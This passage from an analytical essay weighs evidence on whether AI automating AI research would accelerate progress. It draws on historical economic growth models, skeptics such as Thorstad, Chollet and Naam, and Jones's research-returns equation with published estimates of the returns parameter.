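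Defenders of the trend say this shows that a feedback loop can run for decades without an explosion. They are right, but it doesn't show how much the machines contributed. The software may have mattered little because the engineers' own thinking set the pace, as Yudkowsky replies. Or it may have mattered a great deal, but the gain was offset because each new generation of chips was harder to develop. The continuity position depends on the contribution having been large, which a steady doubling time can't establish.

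Even if machine help contributed a lot to the past trend, extending that trend still assumes that automation will stay gradual to the end. Suppose a chip takes 100 engineer-months to design, and each decade software takes over half of the remaining work. The engineers' share falls to 50 months, then 25, then 12.5, and each engineer's output doubles every decade. A trend fitted to those decades includes machine help, and it continues for as long as software keeps halving the remainder. But if software takes over the last 12.5 months all at once, the number of engineers no longer limits output, and the earlier halvings don't show how fast design would go.

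The wider economy also shows little sign of acceleration from computing. *Kurzweilomics Revisited*, published by the Foundation for American Innovation, checked Kurzweil's economic predictions and found no obvious increase in growth above its usual trend. Real growth exceeded 3.5% only in 2004, at the start of the housing bubble, and in 2021, during the recovery from the pandemic recession. Kurzweil's 2024 book acknowledges that productivity is a puzzle, because it should have risen markedly if machines were replacing workers. These figures are evidence against the idea that computing has already sped up everything else, but they are weaker evidence about AI research, which is a small and unusual part of the economy.

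### More people, more ideas

The economic version of the argument is much older, and its additional researchers are people. The economist Michael Kremer set out its best-known form in 1993. A larger population contains more people who might invent something. Their inventions can spread to everyone, because one farmer's use of a better plough design doesn't stop another farmer from using it. Better technology then raises output. For most of history, the extra output fed more children instead of making people richer for long, and those children grew up to have ideas of their own.

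Sandberg gives the model in a few lines. Let L be population, A technology and Y output:

Y = Y₀(AL)^(1−α)

Y/L = constant

dA/dt = bLA

The exponent 1 − α is below 1, so doubling the number of workers with the same technology less than doubles output, because land is fixed. The second equation sets income per person at subsistence level. The third makes the growth rate of technology proportional to the number of people. Together, the equations imply that population grows in proportion to L², which is hyperbolic growth with φ = 2.

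In 1960, von Foerster and his colleagues gave a simpler reason for hyperbolic growth, which Roodman reconstructs in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate* (2020). If two populations each grow by 1% a year, their combined population also grows by 1% a year, whether or not they ever meet. Exponential growth therefore requires no contact between people. If larger populations grow at a higher rate, people must be affecting one another, for instance by copying one another's inventions. According to Sandberg, the world's population stopped fitting von Foerster's curve around 1970, long before the curve's end date in November 2026.

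Roodman studied economic output instead, because he considers it a better indicator of a society's capacity to innovate. His main series starts in 10,000 BCE, with four million people living on about $400 a year each, a total of $1.6 billion in 1990 dollars, and ends in 2019 at $73.6 trillion. Roodman explains the feedback with a small example. An economy starts with one unit of each input, including technology, and produces one unit of output. Over a generation it invests enough to double every input. Twice as many workers and factories, using technology that is twice as good, produce four times as much. The economy then invests this larger output to add four units of each input, which brings each to six and output to 36. Output therefore grows fourfold in the first generation and ninefold in the second.

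Mainstream growth models get steady growth by assuming that technology improves at a fixed rate that does not depend on the economy, as in the economist Robert Solow's standard model. When Roodman let every input both contribute to output and receive investment from it, steady growth almost never occurred, and the modelled economies either exploded or decayed.

To fit such a model to history, Roodman added random shocks whose effects carry forward. An epidemic, for example, might delay the invention of the wheel, and everything after it, by a thousand years. The key quantity is the exponent that measures how strongly the growth rate rises with the level of output, and any value above zero produces hyperbolic growth. Roodman estimated it at 0.55, with a standard error of 0.05, which corresponds to φ = 1.55. Kremer's data on population alone had given 1.22, or φ = 2.22.

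Most of the historical figures lie between the 40th and 60th percentiles of the model's predictions. The model's median date for output reaching infinity is 2047, and Roodman gives a 95% range of 16 years either side. The calculated chance that output never explodes is about 1 in 10⁶⁹. This figure is so small because the calculation assumes the model's form is correct, and Roodman does not offer it as a real probability. He reads the infinity as a sign that the economy is unstable and could either surge or collapse.

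He also tested the model by fitting it only to the data before each date and then checking its prediction against the next observation. Output in 1820, 1870 and 1913 was above the 90th percentile of the model's predictions, so nineteenth-century growth was faster than the earlier record implied. All four observations since 1990 were low in the predicted range.

### One curve or several steps

The misfit around the industrial revolution is the starting point for a rival account. Hanson (1998), in *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, argued that the world economy does not accelerate continuously. It grows at a roughly constant rate for a long time and then switches to a much faster one. His preferred model has three such modes:

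| Mode | Doubling time of world output | When it became dominant |
|---|---|---|
| Hunting | 224,000 years | 2 million BC |
| Farming | 909 years | 4856 BC |
| Industry | 6.3 years | AD 2020 |

The last row looks odd because the world economy was doubling only about every 15 years when Hanson wrote. In his model, the shift from farming to industry was slow and still under way, so growth had not yet reached the full speed of the industrial mode.

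Each mode grew more than a hundred times as fast as the one before. If the next speedup resembles one of the earlier ones, the next doubling time would be between 1.3 and 2.3 weeks. Hanson's dates for the change varied widely, depending on what he assumed to be constant across modes. They included 1976 and 1996, which had already passed, and several between 2067 and 2120.

He checked the method by using only the data up to 1900. The three-mode model then predicted that output would grow 22-fold by 2000, whereas it actually grew 37-fold. A four-mode version predicted 35-fold. But predicting growth within a mode is much easier than predicting the next mode. The predicted doubling time of weeks for the next mode rests on only two economic transitions and an earlier one from the growth of animal brains to the spread of humans, which is little evidence for such a striking number.

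Hanson's account gives weaker support for relying on the trend than Roodman's does. Someone who extended the farming curve in 1700 would have missed the industrial revolution, even though farmers had been improving their tools for thousands of years. AI Impacts' *Was the industrial revolution a drastic departure from historic trends* concludes that if history is a sequence of modes, growth may stay slower than the hyperbola for as long as the current mode lasts, and then become much faster. AI could start the next mode, in which case the present trend would be a poor guide to how fast growth would be afterward.

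Both accounts depend on very uncertain estimates of the distant past. In *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity*, Garfinkel (2020) traced Kremer's population figures for 10,000 to 400 BC to what appears to be a single speculative paragraph in a much older book. Historians have used ancient censuses and similar evidence where they could, but Roodman quotes this line from one widely used set of estimates: "we haven't just pulled numbers out of the sky. Well, not often." The early output figures are not independent evidence, because researchers usually get them by multiplying population by an assumed subsistence income.

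Garfinkel found very little support for hyperbolic growth from the first farmers to the twentieth century. Growth clearly sped up around the industrial revolution, but a single transition explains the data at least as well as a hyperbola does, and the best-grounded archaeological data weakly conflict with the hyperbola. He also found that Kremer's model may no longer predict hyperbolic growth when one of its key parameters is estimated from more recent data.

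In a reply to Garfinkel's post, the AI researcher Paul Christiano accepted much of the criticism of the data but drew a different conclusion. An error of a factor of 1.5 in the population estimate for AD 1 is enough to erase the apparent acceleration between the ancient and medieval periods, and real errors could easily be larger. Christiano thought this removed one piece of evidence for continuous acceleration but didn't support the view that growth rose in separate steps. A model with several steps has more adjustable numbers, so it should fit better, yet it fits the comparatively reliable data since 1500 badly.

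The two sides also test different claims. Garfinkel examined the claim that the growth rate rises in proportion to the size of the economy (an exponent of 1). Roodman estimates an exponent of about half that, which still leads to a singularity, so evidence against exact proportionality does not rule out acceleration. Holden Karnofsky, in *A note on historical economic growth*, calls the fit with accelerating growth reasonable but ambiguous, which seems about right. The ancient record is too poor for a forecaster to tell whether AI would continue an old trend or start a new one.

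### When output stopped producing people

The recent data are much better, and they show growth falling below the hyperbolic trend. According to Roodman, world population growth peaked at 2.1% a year in 1968 and has since halved. The average number of children per woman fell from 4.97 in the early 1950s to 2.47 in the late 2010s. In Kremer's loop, higher output leads to more people, but from about the 1960s, higher output went with smaller families almost everywhere.

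One common explanation, which Roodman takes from the economist Oded Galor, is that better technology made education more valuable, so parents had fewer children and invested more in each. Population could not have followed the curve much longer in any case, because von Foerster's formula required a five-year doubling by 2016, which is impossible for a species that takes well over a decade to reach adulthood. The physicist Sergey Kapitza revised the hyperbola to allow for the limits of human reproduction, and Sandberg reports that population growth in this version stops speeding up and starts slowing down around 2000.

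Davidson (2021), in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth*, used the fall in fertility to reconcile the acceleration of world output over ten thousand years with the constant growth rate of income per person in the leading economies over about the last 150. While extra output still led to more people, all the inputs to growth could rise together, and this feedback accelerated growth. Once extra output stopped leading to more people, the number of potential inventors no longer rose with the size of the economy.

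The same reasoning appears in *Some thoughts on David Roodman's model of economic growth*, which Davidson wrote while working on that report. In the models he finds most plausible, each new idea takes more effort than the last, so an economy needs an exponentially growing population just to keep growing exponentially. Those models give no reason to expect growth to have risen since 1880. But if more output leads to more people, the same equations produce faster-than-exponential growth.

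Fertility cannot be the whole explanation. Roodman notes that population growth in the United States fell from 2.9% a year in the 1820s to 0.7% in the 2010s, while income per person kept growing at an average of 1.7%. If innovation simply tracked population growth, income growth should have slowed. Some economists doubt that recent productivity growth is exponential. Jones, López-Salido and Philippon (2026), in *Is Growth Additive*, find that productivity rises by roughly constant amounts across many countries and periods, so its percentage growth rate slowly declines.

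### AI workers and the old curve

AI could restore the link between higher output and more workers who have ideas, because a company that earns more can buy more chips and run more AI workers on them. A reader made this connection in a comment on *1960 the year the singularity was cancelled*, a widely read essay about the end of hyperbolic growth. AI systems can copy themselves, so human population growth would no longer be the main constraint. Roodman also considers AI the most plausible route to another economic explosion.

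On this reading, an AI-driven acceleration would return growth to a curve that it followed for thousands of years and left only about sixty years ago. AI would take the place of the missing people, and the acceleration would not exceed the long-run trend. This is an ingenious reply to the objection, but a return to the old curve would still look like an explosion to anyone extending the trend of the past few decades. On Roodman's fitted curve, output should have been growing by 6 to 7% a year in 2019, but it had taken 19 years to double, an average of less than 4% a year. Davidson notes that Roodman's model gives an even chance of growth of at least 30% a year by 2043.

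Growth in Roodman's model depends on the level of output, not the date, so each year of slow growth delays the point at which output becomes infinite. If output grows by 3.5% a year until 2035 and AI then fully restores the feedback loop, I estimate from his fitted exponent that this point would come in about 2056 instead of 2047.

It is less clear why growth should stop at the old curve once AI has restored the loop in which more workers lead to more ideas and then to more workers. The speed of the historical loop depended on how long people take to raise and educate children. Companies can copy a trained AI system almost at once, and each new generation of systems can also be more capable than the last, whereas the human brain hardly changed over the whole period. Economic history may therefore offer some support for this pattern of feedback, but it gives no reason to think the loop would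 run at the same speed with machines as it did with people.

The long record also covers total output, while most AI forecasts concern the capability of AI systems. Epoch AI's current trend in the ECI starts in September 2024, and evidence about farming populations in 4000 BC can't show how much of the progress since then came from AI help.

### Slower growth in computing power

A more direct version of the continuity argument starts with computing power, which companies were increasing very quickly while AI capability rose. If that increase slows, progress should fall below the trend unless something else makes up the difference, and AI's contribution to research is an obvious candidate. AI could then make research much faster without making overall progress any faster than before.

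Growth in computing power has already slowed by one measure. In *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* (October 2026), Epoch AI estimates that the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, compared with roughly sixfold in 2023. METR lists slower growth in the computing power used for training among the reasons that capabilities might decelerate, and has written a separate paper on that possibility. In the same note, METR says it can't rule out a substantial acceleration.

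Suppose that better algorithms triple what developers can get from each unit of computing power every year. With computing power growing sixfold a year, the combined improvement is 18-fold. If growth in computing power drops to 2.5-fold, algorithms have to improve 7.2-fold a year to keep the total at 18, which means doubling their efficiency about every four months instead of every seven or eight. In this example, AI could nearly double the speed of algorithmic progress and only just maintain the overall trend.

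The figures don't show this happening yet. Chip sales are an imperfect guide to the computing power that goes into a particular model, and companies use their chips more effectively over time. Epoch AI estimates that the capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in the year to mid-2026, largely because of newer chips, although it expects that pace to slow. More importantly, growth in chip sales slowed before most of the current ECI trend, so the top score rose by 14 points a year while chip sales were growing only 2.5-fold. Reasoning methods may have more than made up for the slower growth in chips, or the slowdown may take longer to affect capability.

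The claim that AI help will be needed just to hold the trend is therefore mostly about the next slowdown in the growth of computing power rather than the last one. If that growth slows again and the ECI keeps rising by 14 points a year, forecasters should consider that AI may be doing a large and growing share of the work, even though the line would look the same if AI had contributed nothing new.

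## The case that self-improvement would slow down

Skeptics of an intelligence explosion argue that research gets harder as it advances, so even if AI systems took over all of AI research, each improvement could help less with the next. Few of them deny that AI already helps with research. The Interconnects newsletter essay *Lossy self-improvement* accepts that self-improvement is real and that AI tools are abruptly changing research jobs, but denies that a fast takeoff will follow.

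### Three strengths of skepticism

People who expect a slowdown may be making any of three claims:

- No infinite growth: AI capability will never reach a mathematical singularity.
- No sustained acceleration: the pace may jump when AI takes over research, but it will then level off or fall unless people keep adding computing power or other inputs.
- No important acceleration: AI will never push progress far enough above the trend to matter much to a forecast.

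Ord shows that growth can keep speeding up without ever becoming infinite, so rejecting infinite growth, as nearly everyone does, rules out very little.

Forecasters should distinguish more carefully between whether acceleration lasts and whether it matters. Suppose full automation raises the pace of progress to ten times the trend overnight, and the pace then halves every year because the remaining problems get harder. The acceleration isn't sustained, and the pace is back at the trend after about three years and four months. By then, however, developers have made about thirteen years' worth of progress at the trend pace. They reach a milestone that the trend put ten years away after about 20 months.

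The numbers are invented, but many skeptical arguments allow for a burst of this kind. According to *The AI Explosion Might Never Happen*, feedback loops often produce spiraling growth for a while, as happened with smartphones from 2010 until the market became saturated around 2015. Williams (2026), in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, notes that predictions of imminent superintelligence combine a view about where AI is heading with a view about speed and scale. A skeptic can agree about where AI is heading and dispute only how fast it will get there.

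### The burden of proof

The philosopher David Thorstad makes the most detailed case for doubting that self-improving AI systems will quickly become orders of magnitude more intelligent than the average human. In *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024), he grants for the sake of argument that general intelligence is a coherent idea and that AI may come close to the human level, but he objects to the claim that such rapid growth would follow.

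Thorstad considers the claim extraordinary, meaning improbable before anyone looks at the evidence, so its defenders need many excellent reasons. Even exponential growth would often be too slow for an explosion. Intelligence would take almost 350 years to rise a thousandfold if it grew 2% a year, and twenty years if it doubled every two years. On Bostrom's curve, it takes less than 18 months. Thorstad adds that fast growth tends not to last. World population rose from 1.6 billion in 1900 to 4 billion in 1975, but the United Nations projected in 2019 that it would level off at around 11 billion, which he calls a relatively modest effect.

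The example does count against infinite growth and endless acceleration, but a sevenfold increase is a large burst and should not be called "modest". The burden of proof is also much lower for a forecaster who expects AI research to run at several times the trend for a few years than for one who expects machines to surpass humans by as much as humans surpass mice.

### When good ideas run out

Thorstad next argues that discoveries get harder to make as the easy ones are used up, much as fish get harder to catch in a pond that nobody restocks. Each billion dollars of drug research, adjusted for inflation, led to more than forty US-approved drugs in the 1950s but less than one by the 2000s. He argues that the difficulty comes from the problems themselves, so replacing human researchers with AI does not remove it.

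The main evidence comes from economics. Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, estimate that doubling the density of computer chips every two years now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. They start from an accounting identity:

growth rate = research productivity × research effort

In their 2017 working paper, Bloom and colleagues measure effort in chips by adding up the relevant research spending of 30 semiconductor companies and 11 equipment makers and dividing it by the wage of skilled workers. The result is the number of researchers that the money could have hired. The 18-fold figure depends on which spending they count, but even their most conservative measure gives an eightfold rise. They find the same pattern elsewhere:

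| Field | Rise in research effort | Fall in research productivity |
|---|---|---|
| Computer chips, 1971–2014 | 18-fold | 18-fold |
| Corn seed, 1969–2009 | 23-fold | 52-fold |
| Soybean seed, 1969–2009 | 23-fold | 19-fold |
| US economy, 1930s–2000s | 23-fold | 41-fold |

Chip density grew at a steady rate only because companies increased their research effort as fast as research productivity fell. If the difficulty of each doubling depends on how far the field has advanced, the growth in effort implies that each doubling took about 14% more work than the one before. A workforce that stayed at its 1971 size would then have managed ten or eleven doublings by 2014 instead of 21 or 22, and the next would have taken nearly eight years.

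Proponents of an explosion reply that none of these fields had a workforce that grew with the field's output. Higher corn yields, for example, did not produce more agronomists. Suppose that each doubling of AI software efficiency lets a company run twice as many AI researchers, and that each doubling takes 14% more work than the last, as it did for chips. The workforce would then grow faster than the work required, so each doubling would take less time than the one before, even though research productivity would keep falling.

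The same reply fails if AI research is more like corn. Corn yields roughly doubled between 1960 and 2015, while research productivity in corn seed fell 52-fold in forty of those years. Doubling the workforce would have made almost no difference against a decline that steep. Falling productivity is therefore compatible with both acceleration and stagnation, depending on how fast it falls compared with how fast the workforce grows. Thorstad allows that falling productivity may not seriously hinder research that goes "a hop, skip or a jump beyond current knowledge", but his argument is about going many orders of magnitude further.

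### More computing power, less than proportional gains

Thorstad also doubts that intelligence grows as quickly as the quantities engineers have improved, such as transistor counts. The best chips had 3,500 transistors in 1972 and 114 billion in 2022, but few people would say that computers had become 33 million times more intelligent. He cites a survey of chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and oil reservoir modeling. In each case, exponential growth in computing power brought only linear gains in performance.

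A post on the blog of Princeton University's Center for Information Technology Policy applies similar reasoning to self-improvement. In chess, extra computing power brings diminishing returns. If designing machines is similar, and a machine's intelligence improves at a rate proportional to the logarithm of its current level, then its intelligence after time T grows like T log T, which is barely faster than a straight line. The post presents this view of machine design as plausible but unproven.

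Much of this evidence depends on the choice of scale. Chess and Go ratings are logarithmic, and each 400-point lead multiplies the stronger player's expected odds by ten. When a program's rating rises steadily, its odds against any fixed opponent therefore grow exponentially. The feedback loop depends on how much more research a better system can do, which a chess rating does not measure.

Thorstad invites his opponents to produce a measure of intelligence that grows exponentially. METR's time horizon, which appeared the year after his paper, is a reasonable candidate, since it has grown exponentially. It doesn't fully meet his challenge, because the computing power behind those models was also growing exponentially, and a given percentage gain in computing power could still be producing a smaller percentage gain in ability.

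### The gaps in Chalmers and Bostrom

These doubts apply to Chalmers's proportionality thesis, that design ability rises in step with intelligence. Chalmers supported it mainly by comparing Alan Turing with an average person. He suggested that the difference in their design abilities was relatively small, but Turing designed a computer while the average person would have designed nothing important.

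Thorstad points out that the Turing example is a single observation from the beginning of computing, when the easy discoveries were still available, so it can't show that the thesis holds through a long series of improvements. Using it as evidence also confuses intelligence with skill at design, since some of Turing's contemporaries were probably more intelligent than he was but much worse at designing computers. And Turing's machines may have had no design ability, in which case they could not have continued the process.

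The criticism is fair, but it leaves the thesis unproven rather than refuted. It also has little bearing on Chan and colleagues' newer argument, which starts from the number of AI researchers a company could run and does not need the comparison with Turing.

Bostrom gave five reasons why recalcitrance, the difficulty of improving a system, might stay low. Three are that engineers could streamline the first computer emulation of a brain, give a system more to read, or run it on better hardware. Thorstad finds these plausible but too weak to support an intelligence explosion. The other two are that a single software insight might be enough, and that a system might cross some threshold in general reasoning and then improve itself rapidly. Both are possible, but Thorstad thinks they only restate the hope that an explosion will happen.

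Thorstad's most interesting criticism concerns Bostrom's use of history. Bostrom supposed that computing systems had doubled in capacity every 18 months under roughly constant effort. If so, the same effort added twice as much capacity each time, and each unit of capacity became easier to add. Bostrom's curve that reaches infinity depends on this assumption. Thorstad replies that effort on chips rose 18-fold, and that doubling a system's hardware does not double its intelligence. He argues that with both corrections, Bostrom's model would not produce even exponential growth.

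Correcting for rising effort does little by itself to weaken Bostrom's case for accelerating growth. The effort needed to double transistor counts rose 18-fold, but Bostrom defined recalcitrance as the effort per unit. Transistor counts rose about three-million-fold over the same period, so the effort needed to add one more transistor fell by a factor of more than 100,000. Including the rising effort in Bostrom's model lowers the exponent φ from 2 to about 1.8, which still gives hyperbolic growth. Growth would be exponential or slower only if doubling a system's intelligence took at least 35 times as much hardware. Evidence from games and forecasting suggests that it might, but there is no agreed scale of intelligence with which to check.

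### Bottlenecks and contact with the world

A process can go no faster than its slowest necessary step allows. In Thorstad's example, engineers speed up nine-tenths of an algorithm's work without limit but cannot speed up the remaining tenth, so the whole algorithm can become at most ten times faster. Self-improvement that relies on new hardware has many slow steps, including mining, building factories and generating electricity. Such a limit is a strong argument against sustained acceleration, but research that ran ten times faster would still produce a decade of progress in a year.

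In a 2017 essay on the implausibility of an intelligence explosion, the AI researcher François Chollet argued that a machine's surroundings would limit its self-improvement. He saw intelligence as always fitted to a particular body and environment. A human brain in the body of an octopus, for example, might not survive for more than a few days. He also argued that most of what people can do comes from language, books, tools and other people, so a better brain in the same surroundings would gain relatively little. In his view, civilization as a whole is the system that improves itself, and science has advanced at a roughly linear pace despite exponential growth in the resources put into it.

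In MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017), Yudkowsky tests Chollet's arguments but does not try to prove that an explosion will occur. The comparison with other apes is a good reason to doubt Chollet's conclusion. A chimpanzee raised in a human home shares much of a child's environment but never learns algebra, so the brain matters a great deal as well. An AI doing research would also start with access to civilization's books, software and computers. Chollet's point is stronger as a warning that an AI system could use up what it can learn from those resources and then have to wait for the rest of the world to produce more.

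Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, developed that idea in their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*. They argue that the external world limits how fast AI can progress, because people and machines can learn many useful things only by trying them in practice. Self-driving car companies had to put their cars on real roads, find and fix rare failures, and expand gradually. A medical trial cannot finish before the patients have time to respond, however quickly an AI system designs the drug.

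This is persuasive for medicine and transport, but AI research is unusual because most of its experiments run on computers. Smith (2026) reports the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel's argument that AI research resembles mathematics, where systems can check their answers and practice thousands of times (*Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*). Models could not reliably add four-digit numbers in 2023, but by 2026 one had solved a Millennium Prize problem in 88 hours.

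The analogy is weak in one respect, because a proof is either right or wrong, while a training method that works in a small experiment may fail in a large one, or may improve test scores without making the model more useful. Patel (2026), in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, agrees with skeptics that models lack some basic abilities to learn and that this makes them less productive, but still expects superintelligence by 2030.

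### Naam's case from current AI data

In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, the futurist Ramez Naam (2026) updates the skeptical argument with data from AI companies. He argues that even fully autonomous AI research would not lead to runaway progress, because every stage has diminishing returns. He estimates that the feedback loop would have to be five to ten times stronger to sustain itself. He mainly disputes that progress would keep accelerating, and still expects it to be extremely fast by the standards of almost any other technology. He admits that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI and that he could be the next to do so.

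Part of Naam's case is that large increases in AI activity lead to much smaller increases in useful research. *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?* (Naam, 2026) reports that OpenAI increased the number of tokens it used per researcher 124-fold but ran only 1.6 times as many experiments per researcher. However, tokens measure how much AI a company uses, not what it gets in return. The number of experiments also doesn't show whether researchers are choosing better ones, and it may depend more on the available computing power than on the quality of the AI. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) cautions that overall progress will probably not keep pace with the company's activity figures, but says its staff broadly have the impression that AI agents are meaningfully speeding up research.

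Time horizons also appear much shorter in real use than benchmarks suggest. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares an extrapolation from benchmark scores with data on how staff at OpenAI and Google use AI. For September 2026, the extrapolation gives a horizon of 26.7 hours, which is 133 times Naam's central figure for OpenAI (about 12 minutes) and 177 times his figure for Google (about 9 minutes). He uses a success rate of 80%, which is much more demanding than the 50% in METR's main measure.

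OpenAI, by contrast, says its systems can carry out well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled person a few days. Both descriptions can be accurate if a system completes some long tasks but fails at many short ones. Real work may also include requests that nobody could complete, which would lower the measured horizon however capable the system is. Even so, Naam's figures suggest a wide gap between well-defined benchmark tasks and real research.

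Naam also argues that holding the pace takes exponentially more resources. Smith reports that the economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas reached a similar conclusion from research spending, with each unit of AI progress costing more than the last. But they also find that progress has accelerated, whereas Naam sees no sign of this. Bloom and colleagues likewise found rising costs during four decades of steady progress in chips. Such costs would stop an AI-driven acceleration only if they rose faster than AI could enlarge the research effort.

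An AI company could try to meet those costs by using many AI workers. Naam thinks that running many agents in parallel mostly makes work faster and does much less to help with harder problems, so even a billion copies of today's models might not produce repeated breakthroughs. Ord has also studied such swarms, and Clark (2026) summarizes the results in *Import AI 475*. A swarm of four agents needed about twice as many total tokens as a single agent to reach the same performance, but it could finish in half the time. Using ten times as many agents achieved as much as giving one agent three to five times as many tokens. At that rate, using a thousand times as many agents would achieve as much as giving one agent 27 to 125 times as many tokens, which is far less than a thousandfold gain but still large. Ord had hoped for lower returns, because he thinks returns this high make an intelligence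 explosion more likely.

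## Do better AI systems outpace the growing difficulty of research?

Each improvement in AI enlarges the research workforce. But skeptics have good evidence that research gets harder as a field advances and that adding researchers increases output less than proportionally. Whether AI would speed up its own development depends on whether the larger workforce outweighs these two effects. Most recent estimates use an equation from economics that combines all three.

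### The growth equation

The economist Charles Jones proposed the equation in 1995 to describe how an economy accumulates ideas:

dA/dt = δ L^λ A^(1−β)

In AI research, the symbols have these meanings:

- A is algorithmic efficiency. When A doubles, developers need half as much computing power to reach a given capability.
- dA/dt is the speed at which efficiency rises.
- L is the amount of research labour.
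- δ is a constant for the productivity of each researcher.
- λ expresses how much extra labour helps. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. Researchers who work at the same time duplicate some of one another's work, so λ is usually below 1. If it is 0.5, it takes four times as many researchers to double the speed.
- β expresses how quickly ideas get harder to find. If β is 0, a workforce of constant size achieves the same percentage gain every year. If β is above 0, the percentage gain shrinks as efficiency rises.

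Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate of efficiency:

growth rate = δ L^λ A^(−β)

While humans do the research, L depends on hiring. If a company stops hiring, its growth rate falls because A^(−β) gets smaller with every advance. Chipmakers avoided this for four decades by employing more and more researchers.

Now suppose that AI systems do all the research. The amount of research labour is then the computing power available for running them, C, multiplied by their efficiency:

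L = C·A

If efficiency doubles, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers. Substituting this into the growth rate gives:

growth rate = δ C^λ A^(λ−β)

With C fixed, the exponent λ − β determines whether the growth rate of efficiency rises or falls. Each doubling of efficiency multiplies the workforce's contribution by 2^λ and makes the next percentage gain 2^β times as hard. If λ is larger than β, the growth rate rises with efficiency, so progress accelerates without more chips or people. This is the case when the returns to research effort, r = λ/β, exceed 1. If r is 1, growth is exponential, and if r is below 1, efficiency still rises, but at a falling percentage rate.

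The exponent φ from the general growth equation equals 1 + λ − β here, where 1 − β is the effect of past discoveries and λ is the feedback added when AI supplies the labour. Ord uses r for this exponent instead of for the ratio λ/β. Both versions of r cross 1 when λ equals β, but their values generally differ otherwise. With λ = 0.75 and β = 0.5, for example, the ratio is 1.5 and Ord's exponent is 1.25.

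### Two worked cases

Suppose that efficiency is tripling every year when AI takes over the research, that the takeover itself doesn't change this rate, and that C stays fixed. The table compares steady tripling with two versions of the equation. One has λ = 0.75 and β = 0.5, so r is 1.5, and the other swaps the values, so r is about 0.67. Efficiency starts at 1, and the pace is the growth rate divided by its starting value.

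| Years after takeover | Efficiency if tripling continues | Efficiency, r = 1.5 | Pace, r = 1.5 | Efficiency, r = 0.67 | Pace, r = 0.67 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 3 | 3.6 | 1.4 | 2.6 | 0.78 |
| 2 | 9 | 24 | 2.2 | 5.8 | 0.65 |
| 3 | 27 | 1,040 | 5.7 | 11 | 0.55 |
| 3.5 | 47 | 445,000 | 26 | 15 | 0.51 |

When r is 1.5, efficiency first doubles in about seven months, and each later doubling takes 16% less time than the one before. The pace reaches ten times its starting value after about 3.3 years, and efficiency becomes infinite in the equation after about 3.6. Most of the departure from the trend comes late. After one year, efficiency is only 20% above what steady tripling would give, which is well within the uncertainty of current measurements.

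When the values are swapped, each doubling of efficiency takes 19% longer than the one before. The growth rate halves in about 3.6 years. Over that time efficiency rises 16-fold, compared with 55-fold if the growth rate had stayed constant.

The value of r determines whether progress accelerates but not how quickly. If λ were 0.3 and β were 0.2, r would still be 1.5, but the pace of progress would take 8.2 years to rise tenfold instead of 3.3. A forecaster therefore needs separate estimates of λ and β, which are harder to get than their ratio.

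The starting pace also matters, because the switch to AI researchers would probably enlarge the workforce at once. Suppose it multiplies research labour by 25 in the case where r is 0.67. Since λ is then 0.5, progress immediately runs at five times its old pace. It slows to the old pace after about 2.9 years, but by then developers have made progress that would have taken almost six years at the trend rate.

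### Estimates from past research

Researchers can estimate r from the period when humans did the work. If efficiency grew at a steady rate during that period, the growth of L^λ must have just offset the growing difficulty, A^β. It follows that:

r = growth rate of efficiency / growth rate of research effort

Both rates are logarithmic. If efficiency triples each year while research effort doubles, r is ln 3 / ln 2, or about 1.6.

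*The Software Intelligence Explosion Debate Needs Experiments* (Ho and Whitfill, 2025) estimates r for computer vision, language models and reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error. It measures research effort by the number of papers published in each field. Its central estimates run from 1.2 to 1.9, including 1.89 for language models (90% interval 1.07 to 3.21) and 1.26 for computer vision (0.73 to 2.09).

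Chan and colleagues calculate that if r stayed at these levels and no other bottleneck appeared, AI progress would become ten times faster within about 1.5 years of full automation. A year's worth of progress at today's pace would then take about five weeks.

The number of papers is a crude measure of research effort, as Ho and Whitfill acknowledge. For example, language models use residual connections, which let information skip layers of a network. That idea came largely from computer vision, so a count of language papers misses the work behind it. Their measure of output is also weak, because it is an average rate of improvement and they had to assume that progress was constant. That assumption may no longer hold now that there are reasoning models.

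Ho and Whitfill also tried a different measure of effort, based on OpenAI's staff and spending from 2022 to 2025. Over that period, the computing power needed to train a model of given quality fell by about two-thirds a year. Staff grew about 2.3-fold a year and spending on computing power about 3.7-fold. The estimate of r is about 0.96 if computing power gets two-thirds of the weight, as its share of research spending suggests, and about 1.3 if staff is the only input. The choice of what to count as research effort can therefore move the estimate across the threshold.

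This second measure has its own flaw because it leaves out research done elsewhere that also benefits OpenAI. Staff and computing power have probably grown more slowly in academia than at AI companies, so including academia would lower the estimated growth in research effort and raise the estimate of r.

If AI researchers also need computing power for experiments, Ho and Whitfill's rough correction would cut all their estimates to about a third, which puts them below 1. However, Whitfill and Wu got divergent results from two ways of modelling that need in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025).

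Other estimates of r are just as uncertain. Eth and Davidson's estimates, which draw on several areas of machine learning and computer science, range from 1 to 4. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) also lists estimates of 1.2 for computer vision (range 0.4 to 3.6) and 0.83 for computer chess (range 0.53 to 1.12).

Most of the central estimates are above 1, which is some evidence for acceleration after full automation. The evidence is not strong, because most of the ranges extend below 1 and the studies use similar methods. If they all mismeasure research effort in the same way, their agreement adds little support.

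The equation may also fail once AI research is automated. Jones designed it for an economy in which the number of researchers and productivity grow by a few percent a year, but automation could increase AI research labour by several orders of magnitude within a few years. The equation has no limit on how much research can happen at once, so with enough researchers it allows any amount of progress in any length of time. Ho and Whitfill object that even infinitely many copies of Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models, could not make infinite progress in five minutes. The copies would have to wait for experiments to finish, and some discoveries depend on earlier ones.

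### How strong the loop is now

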